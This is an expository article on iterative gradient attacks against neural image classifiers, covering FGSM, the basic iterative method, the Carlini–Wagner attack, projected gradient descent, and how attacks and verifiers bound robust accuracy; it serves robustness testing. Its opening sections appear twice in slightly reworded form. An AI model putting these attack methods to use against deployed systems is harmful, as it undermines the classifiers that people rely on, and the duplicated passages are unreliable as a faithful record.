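# Iterative gradient attacks: how they find adversarial examples and test specifications

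## Adversarial examples, perturbation sets and specifications

An iterative gradient attack is a procedure for finding inputs on which a neural network fails. It starts from an ordinary input, such as a photograph that the network labels correctly, and calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the network's error. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, then repeats the process on the changed picture. After each shift, it moves the picture back, if necessary, into an allowed set, such as all pictures that differ from the original by no more than a small amount. The standard form is projected gradient descent (PGD).

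Such a search finds adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually close to an ordinary one, chosen so that a model gives a wrong output. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers had demonstrated them against the linear classifiers in spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found that gradient-based optimisation also produces them for neural networks. Much of the work with these attacks is testing. Developers run them on their own models to look for failures, which are not always wrong labels.

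### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes how each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

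An image classifier takes pixel brightnesses as input and computes a score for each class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The loss measures how wrong the result is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

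Suppose a classifier assigns three-pixel images to one of two classes, "cat" or "dog". Let the logit for "cat" be 3x₁ + x₃ and the logit for "dog" be 2x₂, and let the image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) show a cat. The logits are 1.4 and 1.0, so the classifier correctly predicts "cat". The margin, meaning the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, is 0.4. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.60, and the loss is 0.51.

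Training and attacking both use the gradient of this loss, but with respect to different things. As Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set it out, training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights θ to make the loss small:

minimise over θ: loss(θ, x, y)

An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input by adding a perturbation δ, taken from a set Δ, to make the loss large:

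maximise over δ in Δ: loss(θ, x + δ, y)

In the three-pixel classifier the margin is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the image, (0.2, 0.5, 0.8). The attack uses the gradient with respect to the image, which is the weight vector (3, −2, 1). This gradient shows that darkening the first pixel lowers the margin three times as fast as darkening the third, and that brightening the second pixel also lowers it. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, and the program computes it by backpropagation, the same backward pass through the layers that training uses.

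### Perturbation sets

Without a limit on δ the problem is trivial, since an attack could replace the cat with a picture of a dog. The perturbation set is the set of inputs that the search may use. Most work defines it by a distance from the original and a radius ε, and three distances are common:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
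- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

At ε = 0.1 they permit quite different alterations of a three-pixel image.

| Change to the pixels | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Permitted at ε = 0.1 by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | all three |
| (0.06, 0.06, 0) | 0.06 | 0.085 | 0.12 | L∞ and L2 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.3 | L∞ only |

Under L∞, each pixel can change by up to 0.1, regardless of the others. Under L1, the sizes of the changes can add up to at most 0.1, so if all three pixels change equally, each can move by only 0.033. L2 lies in between and would let each move by 0.058. The difference between the norms grows with the size of the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and moving each by ε produces an L2 distance of about 388ε.

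These differences determine whether the cat image can be misclassified. For a linear model, as Mądry and colleagues show, the worst L∞ perturbation moves every pixel by the full ε, each in the direction given by the sign of its weight. Here that gives the image (0.1, 0.6, 0.7), with logits 1.0 for "cat" and 1.2 for "dog". The margin falls by 0.6 to −0.2, so the image is misclassified. The worst L2 perturbation of the same radius lowers the margin by only 0.374, which leaves it just above zero. The worst L1 perturbation changes only the first pixel and lowers the margin by 0.3. The label is therefore robust at ε = 0.1 in L2 and L1 but not in L∞, and a statement that a model is "robust at 0.1" means little unless it specifies the distance.

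Whether a perturbation changes the classification depends on its direction as well as its size. Of the eight ways to move all three pixels up or down by exactly 0.1, only one gives "dog" the higher logit. Mądry and colleagues report the same pattern in real networks, where random noise seldom produces an adversarial example but a calculated step of the same kind often does.

Researchers choose ε small enough that a person would still assign the perturbed input to the same class. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) used L∞-style radii of 0.1 and 0.3 for handwritten digits and 2/255 and 8/255 for small colour photographs.

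## Adversarial examples, perturbation sets and specifications

An iterative gradient attack is a procedure for finding inputs on which a neural network fails. It starts from an ordinary input, such as a photograph the network labels correctly, and calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the network's error. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error. If the new picture falls outside an allowed set, such as all pictures that differ from the original by no more than a small amount, the attack moves it back into the set. It then repeats these steps from the new picture. The standard form is projected gradient descent (PGD).

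Iterative gradient attacks search for adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually close to ordinary ones, chosen so that a model gives a wrong output. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found that gradient-based optimisation also produces them for neural networks. Much of the work with these attacks is testing, in which developers run them on their own models to look for failures, including failures other than wrong labels.

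### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023, *When to Trust AI*). A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

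An image classifier takes pixel brightnesses as input and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss measures how wrong the result is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

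Suppose a classifier labels three-pixel images as "cat" or "dog". Its logit for "cat" is 3x₁ + x₃, and its logit for "dog" is 2x₂. For the image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), which shows a cat, the logits are 1.4 and 1.0, so the classifier labels it correctly. The margin, meaning the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, is 0.4. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.60, and the loss is 0.51.

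Training and attacking both use the gradient of this loss, but with respect to different things. As Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set it out, training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights θ to make the loss small:

minimise over θ: loss(θ, x, y)

An attack holds the weights fixed and adds a perturbation δ, taken from a set Δ, to the input to make the loss large:

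maximise over δ in Δ: loss(θ, x + δ, y)

In the three-pixel classifier, the margin is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃. Its gradient with respect to the weights (3, −2, 1) is the image (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), and its gradient with respect to the image is the weights. Darkening the first pixel therefore lowers the margin three times as fast as darkening the third, while the second pixel must be brightened to lower it. In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point, and the program computes it by backpropagation, the same backward pass through the layers that training uses.

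### Perturbation sets

Without a limit on δ the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a dog. The perturbation set is the set of inputs that the search may use. Most work defines it by a distance from the original and a radius ε, and three distances are common:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
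- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

At ε = 0.1 they permit quite different alterations of a three-pixel image.

| Change to the pixels | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Permitted at ε = 0.1 by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | all three |
| (0.06, 0.06, 0) | 0.06 | 0.085 | 0.12 | L∞ and L2 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.3 | L∞ only |

Under L∞, each of the three pixels can change by up to 0.1, regardless of the others. L1 instead limits the sum of the absolute changes to 0.1. If all three pixels change by the same amount, each can change by 0.033 under L1 and 0.058 under L2. The difference between the norms grows with the size of the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and changing each of them by ε produces an L2 distance of about 388ε.

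Whether the cat image can be misclassified depends on the choice of distance. For a linear model, as Mądry and colleagues show, the worst L∞ perturbation moves every pixel by the full ε, in a direction set by the sign of its weight. Here that gives the image (0.1, 0.6, 0.7), with logits 1.0 for "cat" and 1.2 for "dog". The margin falls by 0.6 to −0.2, and because it is now negative, the model misclassifies the image. The worst L2 perturbation of the same radius lowers the margin by only 0.374, which leaves it just above zero. The worst L1 perturbation changes only the first pixel, by the full ε, and lowers the margin by 0.3. At ε = 0.1 the label is therefore robust in L2 and L1 but not in L∞, so a claim that a model is "robust at 0.1" means little unless we know the distance.

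A perturbation's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. Of the eight ways to move all three pixels by exactly 0.1 up or down, only one gives "dog" the higher logit. Mądry and colleagues report something similar for real networks, where random noise rarely produces an adversarial example but perturbations in a calculated direction produce many.

In practice ε is small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) used radii of 0.1 and 0.3 in its experiments on handwritten digits, and 2/255 and 8/255 for small colour photographs. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot call such neighbourhoods somewhat arbitrary and conservative. People agree that everything inside a small enough ball belongs to one class, but the full region of constant class is presumably larger and less regular in shape. Other perturbation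 sets include small rotations and shifts of the picture.

### Specifications

Robustness of a label is a requirement on the output for every input in a set. Many other requirements have the same form:

for every x in S, the condition φ holds for f(x)

A statement of this kind is a specification. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the condition that defines S the precondition and φ the postcondition. For label robustness, S is the ball of radius ε around one image, and φ is the condition that the correct class has the highest logit.

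Changing S and φ gives quite different requirements. For a model that writes captions, S might contain every picture within ε of a given photograph, and φ might require a caption of at most 20 words, whatever its content. For the controller of a car, S might contain all sensor readings with an obstacle less than ten metres ahead, and φ might require the brake output to exceed the throttle output. *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing networks that break their specifications, gives comparisons between two outputs as a common example of such constraints.

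Equal treatment is slightly harder to specify because it compares two runs of the model. For example, the model should give the same decision to two loan applicants who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes this as a condition on every permitted input x and its counterpart with the protected attribute switched. To put this condition in the general form, one can join two copies of the model into a single network, feed x to the first copy and the switched version to the second, and let φ compare the two outputs. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) gives a looser version, which requires the same class for all inputs that count as similar.

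The size of S and the strictness of φ both matter. Label robustness around one photograph is a local property, whereas the loan rule covers all possible applicants. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) points out that local robustness alone cannot establish the robustness of the whole network. A strict φ might require that an output not depend at all on a secret part of the input, which Wurm considers the wrong requirement for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will violate this requirement, typically by an amount too small to matter, so a genuine violation can still reflect a badly chosen specification.

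Some requirements, such as the absence of backdoors, cannot be refuted with a single misclassified image. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, that makes the model assign one particular class to any image containing it. Showing that a model has a backdoor therefore requires a patch and an argument that it works on every image. Wurm proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, detecting triggers whose pixels come from a finite list of values is harder than certifying robustness.

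### Refuting and proving

A violation, or counterexample, is an input in S for which φ is false. Falsification is the search for a violation, and verification means proving that none exists. One violation is enough to refute the specification. Anyone can check it by confirming that the input is in S and running the model on it, however the input was found. A single violation does not show how common violations are.

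A search that finds no violation does not prove that the model meets the specification. There may be no violation, or the search may have gone in the wrong direction or stopped too early. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said of ordinary software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They give the example of a model that withstands a one-step gradient attack, which takes little computation, but is vulnerable to attacks that take more.

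For the three-pixel classifier this hardly matters, because a formula gives the exact worst case, so the L2 result above is already a proof of safety. That formula doesn't work for networks with ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active or at zero, and while that pattern stays fixed, the network is as linear as the three-pixel classifier. But a network with 300 ReLUs may have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 10⁹⁰. Wurm shows that checking counterfactual fairness (the loan rule) or monotonicity (for example, that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises) is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, as is checking that outputs stay within given limits. If a network fails one of these specifications, a violation is a short proof that it does. There is no known kind of short proof that works for every network that meets the specification, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

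Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe three possible results of running a verification tool: a proof that the property holds, a violation, or no conclusion. A tool is sound if the property holds whenever the tool reports that it does. A complete tool also always reaches a conclusion, but takes more computing time to do so.

### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

Researchers usually report robustness for a whole test set. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines clean accuracy as the share of test images that the model labels correctly, and robust accuracy as the share that it labels correctly both without perturbation and under every perturbation in the perturbation set. Robust accuracy can't be measured directly because it depends on every allowed perturbation, so attacks are used to find an upper bound on it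 and verifiers to find a lower bound.

Suppose that a model labels 100 test images correctly. An attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of them, and a verifier proves 35 others safe. Robust accuracy on these images is then at least 35% and at most 60%, with 25 images undecided. A stronger attack may lower the upper bound by breaking some of the undecided images, and a better verifier may raise the lower bound by proving some of them safe. If the bounds meet, the robust accuracy is known exactly for these 100 images and this perturbation set. In papers that report error instead of accuracy, an attack gives a lower bound on the error.

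When a paper reports "60% robust accuracy" from an attack alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) ran an exact verifier on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. On every network tested, the verifier proved a higher error than PGD had found, which means PGD had missed some adversarial examples.

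The gap can also be narrow. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) corrected three causes of overestimated accuracy in PGD attacks on networks trained to be provably robust. The corrections changed the measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points, and in one case left it within 0.46 points of the verified lower bound. Such training makes this a favourable case for the verifier.

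Running an attack and a verifier on the same images also checks the software. A correct proof of safety rules out adversarial examples, so if the attack finds one for an image the verifier labeled safe, one of the two programs has a mistake. Doldo and colleagues give this as a reason to attack models even when a proof is available.

### Search with gradients and search by queries

The searcher needs access to the model's internals to compute a gradient with respect to the input. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, which NIST calls query access.

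Black-box attacks differ in how much information the model returns for each query. In a score-based attack, the model returns logits or probabilities, from which the attacker can estimate the gradient. With the three-pixel classifier, raising the first pixel by 0.01 lifts the margin from 0.40 to 0.43, which gives a slope of 3, and two more queries complete the gradient. On the photograph of 150,528 numbers, the same method would need one extra query per number at each step, whereas a white-box attack needs one backward pass. Practical attacks use far fewer queries, and NIST reports that recent ones often succeed with fewer than 1,000. In a decision-based attack, the model returns only the final label. One early method takes a random walk along the boundary between two classes. An attacker can also build a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the results on the real target,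 since adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

A violation refutes a specification whether the search used queries or gradients. If no violation is found, a white-box search normally gives stronger evidence that the specification holds, because it can use more information about the model. NIST says the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against worst-case adversaries and evaluate possible defences. Developers have the weights of their own models, so they have little reason to search without gradients unless something in the model makes the gradients useless. In that case, a query attack can find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.

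## From one gradient step to many small ones, 2013 to 2016

Two groups attacked neural networks with gradients in 2013. One limited how far the input could move and lowered the classifier's score as much as possible within that limit, while the other chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to the input that produced it. Most later attacks take one of these two approaches.

### Gradient descent under a distance limit

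Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, worked on detectors that calculate a score g(x) and label a file malicious unless the score is negative. Starting from a malicious input x₀, their attack solves

minimise over x: g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance. Each iteration takes a step of fixed length against the gradient, followed by a projection if the new point lies farther than d_max from x₀. The search stops when the score no longer falls. This is already the scheme of PGD, and a later survey of attacks on PDF malware detectors, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), uses that name for it.

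Biggio and colleagues first tried their iterative gradient attack on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. They started with an image of a 3 and changed its total grey level by 10 units per step. After 500 steps, the classifier confidently labelled the image a 7, though it hardly looked like one.

For PDF files, the inputs were counts of about 100 keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF, but removing them tends to corrupt the file, so the search could only raise the counts. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight until it reached that keyword's upper limit, then moved to the next. Attackers without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that.

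Neural networks seemed much more robust. Biggio and colleagues traced this partly to a weakness in the search, which stopped after a few steps in flat regions of the score, where the gradient is close to zero. When they added a term that pulled the search towards typical legitimate files, it had a direction to follow again, and the attack evaded the networks more often.

### The smallest change that gives a chosen label

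Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took the other approach. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network output l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The condition "the network outputs l" is hard to optimise directly, so they replaced it with the loss for label l:

minimise over r: c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

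The constant c sets how heavily large perturbations are penalised. They solved the problem for different values of c, searching for the one that gives the closest image with label l. They used a version of L-BFGS that keeps the variables within set limits. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. Because a network's loss is not convex, the result only approximates the nearest adversarial example.

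The method found an adversarial example for every image tested, on every network. On AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, on a scale from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

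Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer between networks. They trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data and enlarged the perturbations made for one of them to 0.1. These perturbations gave the other network an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" that are very improbable but close to almost every ordinary image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number.

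### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS was too expensive for some uses, such as generating new adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

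Under an L∞ limit, the attack can choose each δᵢ separately, as in the three-pixel classifier. The best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives

δ = ε · sign(g)

which raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one backward pass. For a linear model, the answer is exact. The same derivation with an L2 limit gives a step of length ε along the gradient itself.

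The derivation also suggests why such small changes work. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, the step changes the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. For example, the colour photograph has 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and each number changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. If all the changes push the score the same way, it moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a two-class softmax, a move of that size towards the wrong class multiplies its odds by more than 300. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.015.

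Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear components, which are easy to train. Other researchers at the time had attributed the vulnerability to extreme non-linearity.

A logistic regression model, which is linear, had an error rate of 1.6% at separating 3s from 7s before the attack and 99% after it, with ε = 0.25. On all ten digits at the same ε, a linear softmax classifier got 99.9% wrong and a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them. A similar network for small colour photographs got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1, on rescaled pixel values.

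FGSM takes little computation, which made it practical to train on adversarial examples. This training reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel left it at 86.2%. The 17.9% comes from a one-step attack, so it is only a lower bound on the network's worst-case error.

#### Is linearity the cause?

The success of the method is some evidence for the linear explanation, because the method relies on a linear approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved a digit image steadily further in the direction that increases the loss. They found that the wrong labels fill broad, continuous stretches, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. A linear classifier and a maxout network agreed on the wrong class in 84.6% of the cases where both failed. If different networks learn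 similar, roughly linear functions, they should often make the same mistakes, and adversarial examples should transfer between them.

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so one way to test the linearity explanation is to count how many pieces a straight line crosses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, and that the network is considerably less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This is evidence against a strict form of the explanation, though a function with many pieces along a line can still be roughly linear overall. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a rival account, which attributes adversarial examples to features of the data that predict the label well but that small changes can reverse. The attack can work under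 either account because it requires only a useful gradient.

### The basic iterative method

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to choose a step across the whole allowed distance. In a non-linear network, the gradient may point elsewhere long before the step ends. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recalculated the gradient after each:

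X₀ = X

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at Xₙ))

They called this the basic iterative method. Its clipping rule, which is the projection for an L∞ limit, keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 250 must stay between 242 and 255.

The step size α was 1, so each pixel moved by at most one brightness level per step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues chose this rule by judgement, to give a pixel enough steps to reach the edge of the allowed range, with a few to spare, while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

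They tested the attacks on Inception v3, a Google image classifier, using all 50,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The one-step attack halved accuracy even at the smallest ε. Accuracy fell little further as ε rose to 32. It was almost zero at 128, but people could not recognise those pictures either. For ε below 48, the iterative attack reduced accuracy more than the one-step attack and made finer changes to the image. Raising ε further did not make it more effective. A second iterative version aimed for the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, for example an aeroplane when the picture showed a dog. It made the model misclassify most images even at fairly small ε.

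The gain was largest when the attack had to produce a particular wrong class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared the two methods on randomly chosen target classes, searching for the smallest ε that worked on each image.

| Images | One step: success | One step: mean L∞ change | Many steps: success | Many steps: mean L∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
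| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 42% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.19 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 51% | 0.029 | 100% | 0.014 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2% | 0.064 | 99% | 0.01 |

The mean changes include only successful attacks. When any wrong class counted as a success, both methods succeeded on every ImageNet photograph, with the same mean change of 0.004. One step is therefore often enough to cause a misclassification, but rarely enough to produce a specific wrong class out of a thousand.

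### Printed and photographed images

Kurakin and colleagues also printed their images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier. They measured the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after such a transformation. A large fraction stayed adversarial, although the attacks did not account for the camera.

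The iterative attack was at a disadvantage here. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that FGSM images in particular survived printing and photography. This is probably because many small steps produce a finer pattern that depends more on exact pixel values, which printing and photography blur. The test was also fairly mild. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that the camera faced the page almost directly and that the attacks did not aim for chosen classes in the photographs.

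A later experiment suggests that iterative perturbations survived printing poorly because of what the attack optimised, rather than because it took many steps. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the test with six photographs, five of which the classifier labelled correctly both on screen and on paper. After a 12-step attack with ε = 4/255, it labelled none correctly on screen but three correctly on paper. The researchers then printed and photographed the images after every step, calculated the gradient from the photograph, and applied it to the digital image as if printing had changed nothing. This way, the 12-step attack left none correct on paper at ε = 4/255, whereas a one-step attack needed 16/255. Six images are too few to estimate success rates reliably, but they show that iterative perturbations can survive printing.

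### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest change and improved three parts of it. For a target class t, their attack solves

minimise over δ: distance(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

where f is a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that stands in for the condition "the network outputs t". They compared seven candidates and settled on one that uses the logits Z directly:

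f(x′) = max( highest logit of any class other than t − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, f is positive while another class leads and zero once t has caught up. After that, the search can improve only by bringing the image closer to the original, not by making the network more confident. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by that amount.

To keep pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimised w, which can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1: w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. An ordinary optimiser can therefore run without clipping pixels back into range. Clipping can disturb methods that carry information over from earlier steps.

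Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. If c is too small, the distance term outweighs the attack term and the image hardly changes. If c is too large, the first steps move too far towards the target class, and the final image differs from the original more than necessary. On digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger changes. A modified binary search lowers c after a success and raises it after a failure. Their comparison of losses used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, so the attack takes far more computation than FGSM.

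The loss function mattered more than the method used to keep pixels within their limits. On digit images with random target classes, attacks using the logit loss always succeeded, at a mean L2 distance of 3.47 with the change of variables and 3.41 with clipping after each step. Attacks using cross-entropy also always succeeded, but at a mean distance of 4.35. Those using a loss based on the difference between softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44% of images.

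Carlini and Wagner explain this by the shape of the softmax. Between an image and its adversarial version, the target's logit changes almost linearly, but the target's probability is nearly flat near the original image and then rises steeply. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the probability starts to climb, so no single constant suits the whole path.

The complete attack found an adversarial example for every image and target class tested. Under L2, its changes were smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. On ImageNet, its L∞ version needed a mean change of 0.006, compared with 0.01 for the iterative sign method. On the small colour photographs, the iterative sign method did about as well as the L∞ version.

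### The defeat of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner's main test case was defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and colleagues that had cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it also worked against FGSM. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax.
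2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by T.
4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

During training, the second network has to produce logits about T times larger to make up for the division. The logits stay large when the last step removes the division. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482.

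This makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. In a two-class network, the gradient with respect to each logit has a magnitude equal to the probability of the wrong class. If the correct class's logit leads by 4, that probability is 0.018, which is small but usable. If it leads by 400, the probability is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that such programs normally use, so the computer rounds it to zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, because the sign of zero is zero. Targeted attacks have the same rounding problem when they calculate the softmax first.

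The logit loss avoids this because it is a difference between two logits. Its gradient with respect to the logits is 1 for the leading rival and −1 for the target, whether the gap is 4 or 400. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the gradient with respect to the image 100 times larger but leaves its direction unchanged. The defence had left the adversarial examples in place and only made the usual gradient useless, an effect now known as gradient masking.

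Dividing the logits by T again before the softmax also restores the gradient. A short earlier paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), made a similar correction to an existing attack, along with two minor changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. However, FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

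Their new attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks. For random targets, distillation raised the mean L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on small colour photographs, where the changes remained very small. An attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients, because examples made with a large κ on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one.

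## Projected gradient descent, 2017

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the basic iterative method from random points instead of the original image and called it projected gradient descent, its name in optimisation. Although the algorithm was hardly new, they treated it as a general solver for the worst perturbation in a set, measured how consistent its results were, and trained networks to resist it.

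### The algorithm

The inputs are an image x with label y, a perturbation set around x, a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of restarts R.

1. Choose a random starting point x₀ in the perturbation set.
2. Calculate the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input at the current point xₜ.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction s(g) that raises the loss fastest: u = xₜ + α · s(g).
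4. Project: let xₜ₊₁ be the point of the perturbation set nearest to u.
5. Run the model on xₜ₊₁. If it gives a wrong label, stop and return this point. Otherwise, remember the point if its loss is the highest so far.
6. After T steps, go back to line 1, up to R times.

The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but it is the same as descent on the negative loss.

Without the random start, every run would follow the same path and restarts would be pointless. Line 5 matters because a run's last point is not always its best. Doldo and colleagues found that the PGD code in three popular attack libraries always ran all T steps without checking for success along the way. The check should use the label as well as the loss. With three classes, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each is still right, with a loss of 0.92. If it gives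 the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, it is wrong, with a loss of only 0.80.

### The steepest step

A small step s changes the loss by about g · s, the sum of the products gᵢsᵢ. The steepest step is the one that maximizes this sum for a given length α, so it depends on how length is measured. Under L∞, the steepest step is α · sign(g), by the same argument as for FGSM.

Under L2, g · s equals the length of g times the length of s times the cosine of the angle between them. With the length of s fixed at α, the product is largest when s points along g:

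s = α · g / ‖g‖₂

In the three-pixel classifier, an L2 step of length 0.1 against the gradient of the margin is (−0.080, 0.053, −0.027). Of all perturbations with an L2 length of 0.1 or less, this one reduces the margin the most.

Both rules discard the size of the gradient, so making the gradient a thousand times smaller doesn't change the step. This helps when a network is confident and its gradients are small, but not when the gradients round to zero, as in defensively distilled networks.

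### The projections

Projection onto an L∞ ball is the clipping rule of the basic iterative method, which treats each number separately. For an L2 ball, a point within ε of x stays where it is, and any other point moves straight towards x until its distance is ε:

projection of u = x + ε · (u − x) / ‖u − x‖₂

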